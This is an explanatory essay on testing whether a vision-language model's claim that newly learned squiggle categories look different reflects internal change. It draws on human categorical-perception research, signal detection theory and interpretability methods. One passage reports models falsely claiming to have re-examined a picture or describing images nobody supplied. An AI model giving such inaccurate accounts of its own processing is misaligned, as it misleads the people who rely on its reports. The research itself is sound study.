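# Testing whether a model's reports of new perceptual categories reflect internal change

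## The question, and what can change when a model learns a category

Perceptual learning is a lasting change in perception that comes from practice or repeated exposure. Researchers have measured it in people since the 1850s. A person who has learned to sort things into two groups may find it easier to tell apart two items from different groups than two items from the same group that differ by the same amount. Psychologists call this effect categorical perception. AI models also learn categories, and some can produce text about what they have learned. If a model's text after such training states that two kinds of thing now look different, it may reflect a change in how the model processes those things, or something much smaller.

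Suppose a research team trains a vision-language model (an image encoder feeding a language model, so that it can answer questions about pictures) on thousands of squiggles. Each squiggle is a smooth curve through random points and resembles nothing in particular. The squiggles vary slightly in how sharply they bend and in how long and thin they are. The team calls every squiggle that bends less than a certain amount a "tob" and every squiggle that bends more a "vek". Length and thinness don't affect the name. The training data contains only pictures and names, with no descriptions of how anything looks. Before training, the model answered that a tob and a vek from either side of the boundary looked much alike. Afterwards, it answers that tobs and veks "look different". The case is imaginary, but it follows the design of *VLMs Need Words*, in which Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught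 two real models arbitrary names for squiggles of this kind.

### Four explanations of the same answer

The most literal reading is that the model now represents the squiggles differently. A model's internal representation of a picture is the pattern of activity the picture produces inside it, and training may have pushed the patterns for tobs away from those for veks. If so, a tob and a vek near the boundary should produce patterns that are farther apart than before training, and farther apart than the patterns for two tobs that differ by the same amount.

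Training can instead change only the readout, the processing that turns an internal representation into an answer. The smallest such change is a shift in the criterion, the amount of evidence at which the answer switches from "same" to "different". A model with a lower criterion answers "different" more often, even for two copies of one squiggle, but is no better at telling squiggles apart. A larger change to the readout could improve the answers by using information that the model already represented. In both cases, the squiggles should produce the same patterns in the trained and untrained models, even though the answers differ.

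A third possibility is selective attention, which means giving more weight to some features for a particular task. The names depend on bend, so the model may now give bend more weight and length less. It should then get better at telling apart any two squiggles that differ in bend. The gain should be as large for two tobs as for a tob and a vek, with no jump at the category boundary. The extra weight could affect the representation or the readout, so this explanation partly overlaps with the other two.

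Finally, the model may have learned only new words. People usually give different names to things that look different, and their writing reflects this, so a language model that has learned two new names may say that the things they name look different. In that case, its patterns for the squiggles and its ability to tell them apart should be unchanged, and it should give much the same answer about two named groups that it knows only from a written description.

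Researchers who study people have faced all of these rival explanations. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, lists six pitfalls in studies that claim an effect of thought on sight, including confusing what people see with what they judge, shifts of attention, and demand, where subjects guess the purpose of a study and answer to suit it. In one study, people who held a wide rod across the body judged a gap to be narrower than other people did. When Firestone falsely told new subjects that the rod was there to help them keep their balance, the effect disappeared. The earlier subjects may well have been sincere, but their answers were poor evidence that the gap had looked narrower.

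Several of the four changes can happen together. After Shahgir and colleagues taught models names for the squiggles, the squiggles also became easier to match from the models' internal states, so teaching a name may change more than vocabulary. A test therefore has to estimate how much each change contributes.

### What there is to measure inside the model

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts that most vision-language models have. The image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. A small connector, usually a single linear layer, converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. The language model then processes them together with the words of the question, in a sequence where each patch vector or piece of a word occupies one position.

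The language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer each position has its own vector, the hidden state, and the next layer adds something to it. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) gives the step as

H(ℓ+1) = H(ℓ) + f(H(ℓ)),

where H(ℓ) holds the hidden states of all positions at layer ℓ and f is the computation of the next layer. Because the old state stays in the sum, each layer revises the representation and does not start afresh. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. It follows that "the model's representation of a squiggle" is an incomplete phrase until someone names a layer and a position, and the choice makes a difference. Liu and colleagues tested how well the picture vectors in one model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, could match the same point on two different objects. The vectors that entered the language model matched 36.9 percent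 of the points. The best vectors inside it matched 46.1 percent, though that figure is the highest from a search over all layers.

Each position in the sequence can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, so when the picture comes before the question, the states at the picture's positions are the same whatever the question is. If the squiggle comes first, a change in its states after training cannot be a response to the words "do these look different?" in the prompt. Text placed before the picture does alter the picture's states, and Liu and colleagues found that a suitable prefix improved them on three visual tasks. A tester can therefore choose whether the task affects the picture's states by describing it before or after the picture.

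Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Researchers can train all the weights or freeze those in one part of the model, and freezing gives a first hint of where the learning took place. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned vision-language models on questions about diagrams. When they froze the image encoder and trained only the language model, accuracy still rose on every aspect they tested. They infer that the language model had learned to use signals that the encoder already supplied. That seems right about the encoder, but the language model's own layers also process the picture, and fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states there.

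A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one stage of its training, and comparing two checkpoints shows what the training in between has done. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison for the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers had started from a public encoder named SigLIP and trained it further. On the point-matching task the original scored 41.6 percent, against 36.9 percent for the further-trained version, and it was ahead on the other five tasks as well. So training can change what an encoder represents, and for the worse. (Liu and colleagues measured the trained version after its connector, where some of the loss may have arisen.)

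To find out what a model's hidden states contain, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the states alone, such as whether a squiggle is a tob. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but not that the model uses it, a caution that Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, repeats for language models that judge texts. On a third of the questions about art style in one benchmark, Liu and colleagues found the correct information inside the language model but not in its answer. Because bend is visible in the picture, a probe would very likely separate tobs from veks even before the model was trained on the categories. The probe's success after that training is therefore little evidence of internal change unless someone has run the same probe on the untrained copy.

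### Two meanings of "attention"

The operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, is called "attention", but psychologists use that word for something else. At each layer, the operation compares a position with the others available to it, weights each by how well they match, and mixes in their contents in those proportions. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention in the psychological sense as the flexible control of limited resources. In a typical experiment on attention to features, people who expect lines of a certain slant detect faint lines of that slant better than others, and the expectation can change from one trial to the next. The transformer operation has no obvious component that the task controls in this way. In Lindsay's view it has more to do with building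 a good encoding, and its closest relative in psychology may be priming, the effect of one stimulus on the processing of the next.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, tested the attention operation in five families of image models. It grouped parts of a picture that shared features such as colour. When one item stood out, such as a red shape among black ones, the operation generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background, whereas a person would notice the item that stood out.

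High attention weights along the bends of a vek are therefore not evidence of selective attention to bend. These results do not rule out selective attention in vision-language models, however. The image models that Mehrani and Tsotsos tested received no instructions, whereas a language model can receive a task before the picture, and the prefix result of Liu and colleagues shows that such text has an effect. Whether training has put more weight on a feature is a question about behaviour and hidden states, whatever the operation responsible is called.

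### What "perceptual" means for a model

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, use "perception" to mean both visual processing, most of which is unconscious, and the conscious experience that results. In a model, we can measure only the processing. Here, a change counts as perceptual if it alters how the model encodes the input, rather than how the model later uses that encoding. This definition does not depend on whether the model has conscious experience, and finding that its states for tobs and veks have moved apart would not settle that question.

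Encoding and later use are less distinct than the definition suggests. In LLaVA-OneVision, the information needed to outline objects builds up in the picture's vectors until about layers 14 and 15, then drops steeply. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the later layers' shift toward producing text. When the picture comes first in the prompt, a workable rule is to count the states at the picture's positions as encoding and whatever happens at the question and answer positions as readout.

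### Easier than with people, and harder

Researchers who study human learning have argued for years over a similar question, whether practice refines the brain's sensory representations or improves the readout of representations that stay the same. They have to study this indirectly. In *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* (Jin, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), 41 people practised spotting contours in visual noise for seven days while a weak random current ran over the visual cortex at the back of the head, over parietal areas involved in decisions, or over neither (the sham condition). Both kinds of real stimulation increased learning, but only the parietal kind reliably helped people with contours they had not practised. The result suggests that both regions contribute, but it cannot show what changed in either, because the current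 makes a region more excitable without revealing what the region represents.

Better behavioural data may not settle the matter either. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* (2020) presents a model of how people's encoding of faces changes once they have learned to sort them. The model would make the same predictions if the encoding had stayed fixed and a later readout stage had scaled its output. The researchers still favour a change of encoding, partly because the effects of such training carry over to unrelated tasks, while readout is usually specific to one task. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on how readout usually works, which may not hold in this case.

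Every state of an artificial network can be "recorded, replaced, and restored", as Laubrock puts it, and the untrained copy is still available after training. A team can show the same squiggle to both copies and compare their hidden states number by number. It can also use activation patching, which means inserting the untrained model's states for a tob and a vek into the trained model at the same layer and positions, and then ask the question again. If the answer is still "different", the trained model does not need the new states at that layer to produce that answer. No one can run these tests on a person, because the brain as it was before the lesson no longer exists afterward.

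A language model's report that its perception has changed is hard to interpret, because the model has read a great deal of text by people who describe learning to see and can produce the same descriptions without any such change of its own. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) shows how little a model's answers can depend on the picture. When researchers altered well-known visual illusions so that the correct answer changed, many models still gave the old one. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) lists related findings, including models that describe images nobody has supplied and models that claim to have looked at a picture again when they have not. It also reports that models were partly accurate about dispositions they acquired in training, which is closer to the case of the squiggles. A model that says "they look different now" could therefore be correctly describing its internal representation,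 but we can't tell from the sentence alone.

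## Categorical perception in people, and the criticism of the evidence

People who have learned two categories often say that members of one look different in kind from members of the other. In *Psychophysical and cognitive aspects of categorical perception* (1987), Harnad points out that nobody can test such a statement objectively, because the speaker's word is the only evidence for it. But researchers can measure the smallest difference the speaker can detect, and most experiments on categorical perception compare that limit across a category boundary with the limit within a category.

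### Predicting discrimination from names

Alvin Liberman and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 1957. They synthesised 14 syllables that ran in equal steps from "be" through "de" to "ge", pronounced with the vowel of "gate". The syllables differed only in the starting frequency of a short sweep of sound at the beginning. In the identification task, listeners heard one syllable at a time and named its consonant. In the discrimination task, known as ABX, they heard two different syllables, A and B, and then X, a copy of one of them, and said which one X matched.

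Because the steps were equal, the experimenters could compare matched pairs, which differ by the same amount but lie either across a category boundary or within a category. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), in *Categorical perception*, report that the names changed abruptly, from "b" to "d" at about the fourth syllable and from "d" to "g" at about the ninth or tenth, and that discrimination was best near those two places. Larger steps made the task easier everywhere, but discrimination was still best near the boundaries.

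A bolder hypothesis is that listeners retain nothing of a syllable except its category. In that case, the names they give in the identification task should fully predict their scores in the discrimination task. For two categories, the prediction is

P(correct) = ½[1 + (p1 − p2)²],

where p1 is how often listeners give syllable A a particular name, such as "b", and p2 is how often they give that name to syllable B.

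Suppose listeners call A "b" 90 percent of the time and B "b" 10 percent of the time. The difference is 0.8, its square is 0.64, and the formula predicts 82 percent correct. Counting trials gives the same answer. In 82 of every 100 trials, A and B receive different names, and the listener chooses the one with the same name as X. X occasionally gets the wrong name too, so the listener is right in 73 of these trials and wrong in 9. In the other 18 trials, A and B receive the same name, so the listener guesses and is right in 9, for a total of 82 correct answers.

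Suppose the rates are 95 percent and 85 percent. The difference is 0.1, its square is 0.01, and the prediction is 50.5 percent, barely better than guessing. The two syllables in this pair could be just as far apart in frequency as those in the other pair.

Pollack and Pisoni (1971), in *On the comparison between identification and discrimination tests in speech perception*, derived the general version. Let Q be the chance that two presentations of A receive the same name, S the same chance for B, and R the chance that A and B receive the same name. Then

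P(correct) = ¼[Q + S + 2(1 − R)],

which reduces to the shorter formula when there are only two names. They also found that the prediction is identical for two other tests. In one, listeners hear two sounds and answer "same" or "different". In the other, they hear two pairs of sounds and say which pair is more alike. So if listeners used nothing but names, it should make no difference which test they took. Real scores do differ between tests, and Pollack and Pisoni concluded that the cause must be what each test requires of the listener.

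Listeners usually discriminate better than the formula predicts, so they must retain some detail besides the category. Few researchers now defend the bold hypothesis, and the usual evidence for categorical perception is only the peak in discrimination at the boundary. Even a clear peak doesn't show what caused it. Four-month-old infants are already more sensitive to differences in some of the places where adults have boundaries, and Goldstone and Hendrickson note that the boundaries in languages may have developed where hearing was already sharp. To test whether learning a category can produce a peak, researchers have to teach people a new category with a boundary in an arbitrary place. If a peak then appears there, it is called acquired categorical perception.

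### Teaching people new categories

Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, used 16 squares, made by combining four sizes with four levels of brightness. Some people learned to sort the squares by brightness, with the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and others learned to sort them by size. Afterwards, everyone saw pairs of squares that were either identical or one step apart and judged whether they were exactly the same. Goldstone measured sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person distinguishes identical pairs from different ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer.

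People who had sorted by brightness became better at detecting differences in brightness along the whole range than people who had sorted by size or had no training. The improvement was largest at the category boundary. Selective attention to brightness would explain the general gain but not the extra gain at the boundary. Goldstone never found that people became worse at telling apart members of the same category along the dimension they had used for sorting, so the peak at the boundary came entirely from improvement.

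Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998) found a different pattern in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*. They found no effect when their stimuli varied on only one dimension, but with more complex stimuli, members of the same category came to seem more alike. Acquired categorical perception may be real and still depend on the materials, so a test that finds none with one set of pictures is weak evidence about others.

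Many of these studies ask people to rate how similar two things look, which is quicker than measuring discrimination but easier to misinterpret. Someone who has just learned that two squiggles are both called "tob" may rate them as more similar because they share a name. Goldstone, Lippa and Shiffrin (2001), in *Altering object representations through category learning*, tried to avoid this problem by having people rate trained objects against a neutral object that belonged to neither category. Suppose that before training, one tob scores 3 for similarity to the neutral object and another scores 6, and that after training they score 4 and 5. The two tobs are now closer in their rated similarity to the neutral object. Their shared name cannot easily explain this, because nobody was rating them against each other and the neutral object has no name to match.

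Goldstone and colleagues found changes of this kind, mostly among objects from the same category. They also found that the names biased ratings, mostly for objects from different categories. This bias is a problem for studies that use ordinary ratings, because the names most distorted judgements that two objects now look more different. Comparing each object with a neutral one also doesn't rule out a change in attention. If people simply stop paying attention to a feature on which two objects from the same category differ, their ratings of those objects against the neutral object will converge too.

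*Category bias in similarity ratings* (2023) reports data from 209 students who learned to sort nine blended faces into three families. For one group, the faces in a family were blends of the same "parent" face and so shared features. For the other group, no two faces in a family shared a parent, and students had to memorise the surname of each face. If a shared surname were enough to raise similarity ratings, both groups should have shown a bias, but only the group whose families shared features did. This fits poorly with the name bias that Goldstone and colleagues found, though people may also be less inclined to use a surname as a clue to resemblance when it plainly conflicts with what they see. The researchers attribute the bias to attention shifting toward the useful features, so the experiment is evidence against names as the explanation, but it does not show that the faces looked any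 different to the students.

### Learners and non-learners

Practice can make things easier to tell apart even without categories. Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019), in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, dealt with this by making the categories so hard that many people failed to learn them. People had to sort black-and-white textures, built from hundreds of tiny patterns, into "Kalamites" and "Lakamites". The patterns came in six opposed pairs. In the easiest version all six pairs distinguished the categories, and in the hardest only three did, while the rest varied at random. Because the patterns were scattered over the whole texture, there was no obvious detail to look for or describe.

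Each participant saw 400 textures in about 40 minutes and was told after each answer whether it was right. The researchers counted people as learners if they reached 80 percent correct and stayed there for at least the last 60 trials. Some of the 42 people in the first experiment repeatedly rose above that level and fell back, so the researchers put them in a separate "borderline" group. Overall, about half the participants learned the categories.

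Participants rated how different the two textures in each pair looked, before and after training. After the training, learners rated textures from different categories as more different and, to a smaller extent, textures from the same category as more alike. Non-learners showed no significant change in either rating, although they had seen as many textures and received as much feedback. Repeated exposure therefore cannot explain the result.

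The researchers also recorded electrical activity from 64 scalp electrodes. In learners, a late positive wave over the parietal region, usually associated with decisions, grew larger. An early wave over the visual cortex, the N1, usually associated with perception, became more negative. (The abstract calls this a decrease in amplitude, presumably because the N1 is a negative wave.) The late wave correlated with sorting accuracy, and the N1 correlated with how far apart the two categories had moved in the ratings. Neither wave changed significantly in non-learners.

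This is some of the best evidence that learning a category changes perception in people, but it has gaps. People were not randomly assigned to be learners, so those who succeeded may have been more attentive from the start. Only learners could use the names when making their final ratings, so comparing them with non-learners does not remove the name bias. The N1 helps because it comes so early, but the researchers recorded it while people were sorting textures. Learners knew what to look for during that task, and attention can also alter early visual responses.

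In 2025 the same laboratory reported a version with line drawings of fish, whose distinguishing features were local and easy to put into words. It trained 96 people, and about 40 percent learned the categories. As before, learners' ratings changed to show separation between the categories and compression within them, and the late wave grew again. This time the early change was in the P1, a positive wave between 80 and 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Both experiments therefore found an early change only in learners, but in different waves, which makes it harder to say what the change is. A single mechanism may not explain the results for both kinds of picture.

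### Memory and the ABX task

Categorical perception now has a poor reputation in speech research, where the idea began. In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) calls it an artefact of task demands. McMurray argues that 50 years of work have ruled out the strongest forms and produced little strong evidence for any form. On this account, listeners encode speech sounds largely continuously and keep the fine detail, which helps them revise a wrong first impression.

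Much of the criticism concerns memory. To answer an ABX trial, a listener has to remember A and B until X arrives. Memory of the exact sound fades quickly, but a name such as "b" is easy to keep, so listeners may compare names instead of sounds. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that tested this explanation. Schouten and colleagues gave listeners the same sounds in several discrimination tasks. The less a task depended on memory, the better listeners could tell apart sounds from one category, and in the least demanding task, performance was unrelated to the category boundary. Longer gaps between the sounds made performance more categorical. The ABX task also strongly biased listeners' decisions, rather than their hearing, towards answering that X matched B, the sound they had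 heard most recently.

Reaction times support the same conclusion. Pisoni and Tash played pairs of sounds and asked listeners whether they were the same. Listeners took longer to answer when the sounds differed slightly within one category than when they were identical, so they had registered the difference even though they answered "same". In *Grouping in object recognition*, Pelli, Majaj and colleagues (2009) mention an even simpler test, in which listeners hear one sound per trial and say which of two fixed alternatives it was. People could then detect much smaller differences than in the ABX task, and the smallest difference they could detect did not depend on where their language's category boundaries lay.

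An experiment on brain responses to spoken words is consistent with these results. *Continuous Perception and Graded Categorization* reports that about 100 milliseconds after a word began, the N1 response still varied with the acoustic detail of its first consonant, regardless of the category listeners put it in.

Identification tasks can also mislead. Suppose a listener hears a syllable as somewhat more like "b" than "d". If the only choices are "b" and "d", and the listener always picks the likelier one, they will answer "b" every time. The curve will have a sharp step even though the listener heard the sounds as continuous. Apfelbaum and colleagues explain that the reverse can also happen. If people hear only categories but sometimes hear the wrong one, the average over many trials will slope gently and look continuous. The steepness of the curve alone is therefore weak evidence of what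 happens before the choice.

Hanley and Roberson (2011) raised a further problem about typical and untypical members of a category. In the pair with naming rates of 95 and 85 percent, the 95 percent item is the more typical. If a listener uses only names, as the prediction formula assumes, the expected score is 54.5 percent when X is a copy of the typical item and 46.5 percent when X is a copy of the untypical one. These average to the 50.5 percent given earlier. When the two items receive different names, it is usually because the untypical one has received the rarer name. A fresh copy of it will probably get the common name and seem to match the wrong item. If the category had made the two items look more alike, both versions of the trial should be equally hard. Hanley and Roberson argued that this kind of asymmetry in published data showed that people named untypical items inconsistently,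 with no distortion of what they saw.

*What good is goodness?* proposes another explanation for such asymmetries, which is that people compare things with reference points (examples that serve as standards). These comparisons would produce both the advantage at boundaries and the asymmetries within categories. An asymmetry is therefore a reason to doubt the simplest account of perception, but it does not prove that people were using names. For the squiggles in the last section, a tester should at least record which member of each pair is nearer to the middle of its category and use each as the target equally often.

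### A boundary effect without a change in perception

*The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (Cibelli, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise account of how memory could produce these results. In its model, people remember a colour by combining a detailed but uncertain record of it with the typical colour of its category, and they rely more on the category when the record is less certain.

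For example, suppose typical green is at 0 and typical blue at 10 on a scale of hue, with the boundary at 5, and people give a weight of 0.9 to the record and 0.1 to the typical colour. They then remember a green at 4.5 as 4.05 and a blue at 5.5 as 5.95, so two colours that were 1 unit apart are 1.9 apart in memory. They remember two greens at 2.5 and 3.5 as 2.25 and 3.15, which are only 0.9 apart. After a delay, the record might get a weight of only 0.6. The pair across the boundary would then be 4.6 apart in memory, and the pair of greens 0.6. This is the pattern of categorical perception, even though the record of each colour has not changed.

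Cibelli and colleagues compared the model with data from English speakers, who recreated colours on a colour wheel either with the original in view or from memory after a short delay. The speakers' errors leaned toward the typical colours, and more strongly after the delay. A version of the model that used both "green" and "blue" fitted the data better than one with no categories. Its mean squared error was 0.00042 against 0.00099 after the delay, and 0.00008 against 0.00011 with the colour in view. The model predicts the small difference in the second case, because someone looking at a colour has little need of its category. The model could also explain why some experiments find effects of categories and others do not.

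Memory can also shift away from the typical colour, toward the edge of the category, as Kelly and Heit (2014) found in *Representational shifts made visible*. They showed people a red or green patch for 300 milliseconds and tested their memory for it half a second or five seconds later. The shift was the same whether people had just named the colour or only said whether they liked it, so it did not depend on being asked for a name. A model in which memory shifts only toward the centre of each category cannot account for this.

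This criticism leaves a narrower idea than the one Liberman and colleagues proposed. The speech experiments refute the view that people discard everything but the category, but Goldstone's experiment does not depend on that view. It requires only that training improved discrimination more at the boundary than elsewhere, which can happen while people keep a great deal of detail within a category. The criticism about memory does apply to Goldstone's experiment, unless the two squares were shown together or close enough in time that names gave little help.

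Some other results are hard to explain by names alone. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe an experiment in which Notman and colleagues taught people to sort striped patterns by the angle of the stripes. Sensitivity improved only in a narrow range around the angles that mattered. The researchers inferred from this narrow transfer that the change occurred at an early stage of vision, where cells respond to narrow ranges of angle, but they did not examine the cells themselves.

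### What counts as an equal difference

The value of a matched pair depends on the measure used to match it. Two pairs of colours may differ equally in wavelength, yet the colours in one pair may be much easier to tell apart because the eye is more sensitive in that part of the spectrum. This is a particular problem at the boundary between blue and green, where much of the research was done. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* notes that this boundary coincides with a direction in colour space along which the visual system is naturally more sensitive, and that category effects often disappear once researchers make the pairs equally easy to discriminate.

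Researchers usually equate the differences between stimuli by measuring them in just-noticeable differences (JNDs), the smallest differences that people can reliably detect. Two pairs that are each three JNDs apart should be equally easy to distinguish, whatever their distance in physical units. When He and colleagues (2014) equated colours this way, the categories affected only later brain responses, which the researchers took to follow perception. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* similarly summarises the evidence from brain recordings as showing that colour categories have effects mainly at late stages that researchers associate with attention.

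Forder, He and Franklin (2017), in *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception*, obtained a different result with the same precaution. They tested two groups of people, one that grouped a colour on the border of blue and green with a clear blue, and one that grouped it with a clear green. Everyone saw the same colours, equated in JNDs, so the colours themselves could not explain a difference between the groups. People watched without having to judge the colours, and a category effect appeared after 100 milliseconds, with another over the front of the head at about 250 milliseconds. Neither side has enough evidence to settle whether colour categories reach early vision.

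The size of the difference between colours may matter too. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* cites measurements by Witzel and Gegenfurtner around a full circle of hues, in which JNDs showed no relation to the boundaries between colour categories. Experiments with easily visible differences have often found a category effect, so a test that uses only barely detectable differences could miss one.

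Equating by JNDs can itself hide an effect of learning. If learning the category improved discrimination at its boundary, a JND there is now a smaller physical step, and pairs built from JNDs measured after learning will cancel out the improvement. Researchers studying colour in adults have to measure after learning, because adults learned the colour names long ago. With a new category, they can measure JNDs before training and use the same pairs afterward.

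### Judgement that passes for perception

Three of the six pitfalls on Firestone and Scholl's list came up in the last section: judgement mistaken for perception, shifts of attention, and demand. The other three also apply to experiments on categories. The stimuli may differ in an uncontrolled basic feature, such as brightness. The task may depend on memory or recognition. Researchers also tend to look for an effect where their theory predicts one, and seldom where it predicts none.

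Firestone and Scholl named the mistake behind this last pitfall the El Greco fallacy. El Greco painted unusually elongated figures, and some people suggested that he had an eye defect that stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas as well as his view of the model, so he would have had to paint normal proportions to make the two look alike. The defect therefore cannot explain the elongated figures.

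Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning in an experiment. They repeated a study in which people who had recalled doing something unethical rated a room as darker than people who had recalled something ethical did, but they replaced the numbers on the rating scale with grey patches. If guilt made things look darker, it would darken the room and the patches equally, so the changes would cancel out and people should choose the correct patch. The effect appeared anyway, so it could not have been a change in how dark things looked.

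The colour-wheel experiment by Cibelli and colleagues has the same structure. Suppose the category "green" makes a borderline green look greener than it is. The matching colour on the wheel should look greener too, so a person who can see both ought to choose the right one. Errors that lean toward typical green are therefore poor evidence that the category has changed how colours look. They fit the explanation that Cibelli and colleagues give, in which the category enters when people reconstruct the colour. (The cancellation may not be perfect, since the wheel surrounds each colour with its neighbours and the original patch appears without them.)

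Firestone and Scholl's paper drew many replies. Gary Lupyan, among others, argued that attributing an effect to attention does not rule it out as an effect on perception, since attention changes the activity of sensory areas. Other replies argued that the paper's categories are less clear than they seem. Kelly and Heit, for instance, describe the line between perception and memory as vague and possibly false, because researchers already speak of memory milliseconds after a stimulus arrives. Both objections have some force against the claim that cognition never affects perception, but they do not weaken the pitfalls as a checklist, because an experimenter still has to know whether attention or memory produced the result, however those terms are defined.

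Firestone and Scholl were also mainly concerned with whether people's current beliefs or desires change what they see, not with slow changes through practice. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think that a month of sorting squiggles alters vision, and could use their list to judge whether a particular experiment had shown it.

### The controls that survive

The first requirement is a set of pairs matched, before any training, for how easily they can be told apart. For the squiggles, the experimenter finds steps of bend that an untrained observer discriminates equally well across the whole range, then places the boundary between tobs and veks at an arbitrary point. A second group can learn a boundary somewhere else, so that pairs that straddle one group's boundary fall within a category for the other. If the peak in discrimination moves with the boundary, natural sensitivity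 cannot be the cause. The set should include both hard and easy pairs.

Testing the same observers before and after training shows whether anything has changed, which a single test after training cannot. It does not show why, because taking the test twice is itself practice and may improve people's results on every pair. Researchers therefore need to check whether the boundary pairs improve more than the others.

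Comparing learners with people who had the same exposure but did not learn the categories separates the effect of learning from that of exposure. When the comparison group is made up of people who failed to learn, as in the experiments with textures and fish, it may differ from the learners in motivation or attention. An experimenter can avoid this by giving some participants the same pictures with names assigned at random, so that they see and hear just as much but have no rule to find. The memorised surnames in *Category bias in similarity ratings* come close to this control, with the further advantage that people did learn names.

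The hardest control is a task that does not encourage people to label the items. Showing both items at once reduces the need for memory, and Roberson and colleagues found that doing so removed the category effect for colours. Another method is to occupy the verbal system. When Winawer and colleagues had people do a verbal task while comparing shades of blue, the advantage for colours with different names disappeared, but it remained when the added task was spatial. Goldstone and Hendrickson take this to mean that people were silently naming the colours as they saw them.

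Another control is to ask people about something unrelated to the category. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Folstein and colleagues taught people to categorise pictures of cars, then scanned their brains while they judged only whether two cars had appeared in the same place. Although the category was irrelevant to this task, areas of visual cortex responded differently when the cars differed in the way that had mattered during training. Names are unlikely to explain that result, but a lasting habit of attending to the trained feature could, and none of these four controls rules out such a habit.

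## Changed judgement: a shifted criterion or better discrimination

A shift in the criterion is the simplest alternative to a change in perception, and the model's answers alone are usually enough to detect it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, uses two numbers to separate such a shift from a real gain in discrimination.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a tester shows a model many pairs of squiggles, half of them identical and half not, and asks whether the two squiggles in each pair are the same. The hit rate, H, is the share of non-identical pairs that the model calls "different". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of identical pairs that it calls "different".

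The theory assumes that every pair yields some amount of evidence for a difference. The amounts for identical pairs form a bell curve, and the amounts for different pairs form another bell curve of the same width, higher up the scale. The judge answers "different" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. Sensitivity and the position of the criterion are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

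where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The value of c is the distance of the criterion from the point midway between them, and a positive c means that the judge is reluctant to answer "different".

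| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| After a pure shift in criterion | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
| After a real gain in discrimination | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |

Hits rise from 69 to 84 percent in both trained cases, so a tester needs identical pairs as well as different ones to tell the cases apart. After the pure criterion shift, the model calls half of the identical pairs "different" and makes slightly more mistakes overall than before training.

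Some biases do not show up in c. Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, had 55 people practise simple listening tasks over several days. Their bias decreased with practice, even in forced-choice tasks, which researchers often treat as free of bias. In those tasks, people favoured whichever answer had been correct on the previous trials, rather than one answer throughout. A bias that keeps changing direction should largely cancel out of c, but it still causes mistakes, so losing it can look like a rise in d′. With a language model, a tester can prevent this by asking each question in a new conversation.

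### Listeners with a new speech boundary

In 2008, researchers at the University at Buffalo tried to separate the two explanations in people who had learned to hear a speech sound differently. In earlier experiments, listeners had heard a sound between "s" and "sh" in place of the "s" in words such as "legacy". Afterwards, they labelled more of these in-between sounds "s". Most researchers inferred that the listeners' phonetic categories had changed. But while hearing the words, the listeners had been deciding whether each item was a real word, which is easier for someone who readily labels the odd sound "s". They might have acquired only a bias towards that label.

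The first of two experiments had 88 listeners. Half heard the ambiguous sound in place of "s" in 20 words, and the other half heard it in place of "sh" in 20 words such as "parachute". Everyone then took two tests on seven sounds that ran in steps from "ah-she" to "ah-see". In the first test, they named each sound. The second was an AXB discrimination test, which is like ABX except that the sound to be matched comes in the middle.

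The two groups' naming differed by 5.5 percentage points in the expected direction. In the AXB test, both groups were at chance near the ends of the range and close to 70 percent correct in the middle. The pair on which listeners did best was one step nearer the "s" end for those who had learned to treat the ambiguous sound as "sh" than for the other group.

Listeners don't have to name the sounds in the AXB test, so a bias that operated only when they had to give a name would not have moved the peak. But the researchers pointed out that listeners might do the test by silently naming the sounds, in which case biased names would move the peak too. This could still be true, because although the scores were generally better than the naming formula in the last section predicts, they rose and fell across the pairs as it predicts.

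The researchers therefore applied signal detection theory to the naming data. They modelled the evidence from each of the seven sounds as a bell curve, then calculated d′, the distance between neighbouring curves, and a single criterion for choosing between the names. A bias should move the criterion, whereas a change in the categories should change the distances between the sounds. The three middle sounds lay 0.36 to 0.66 units of d′ apart in the two groups, and the criterion was 2.05 in both.

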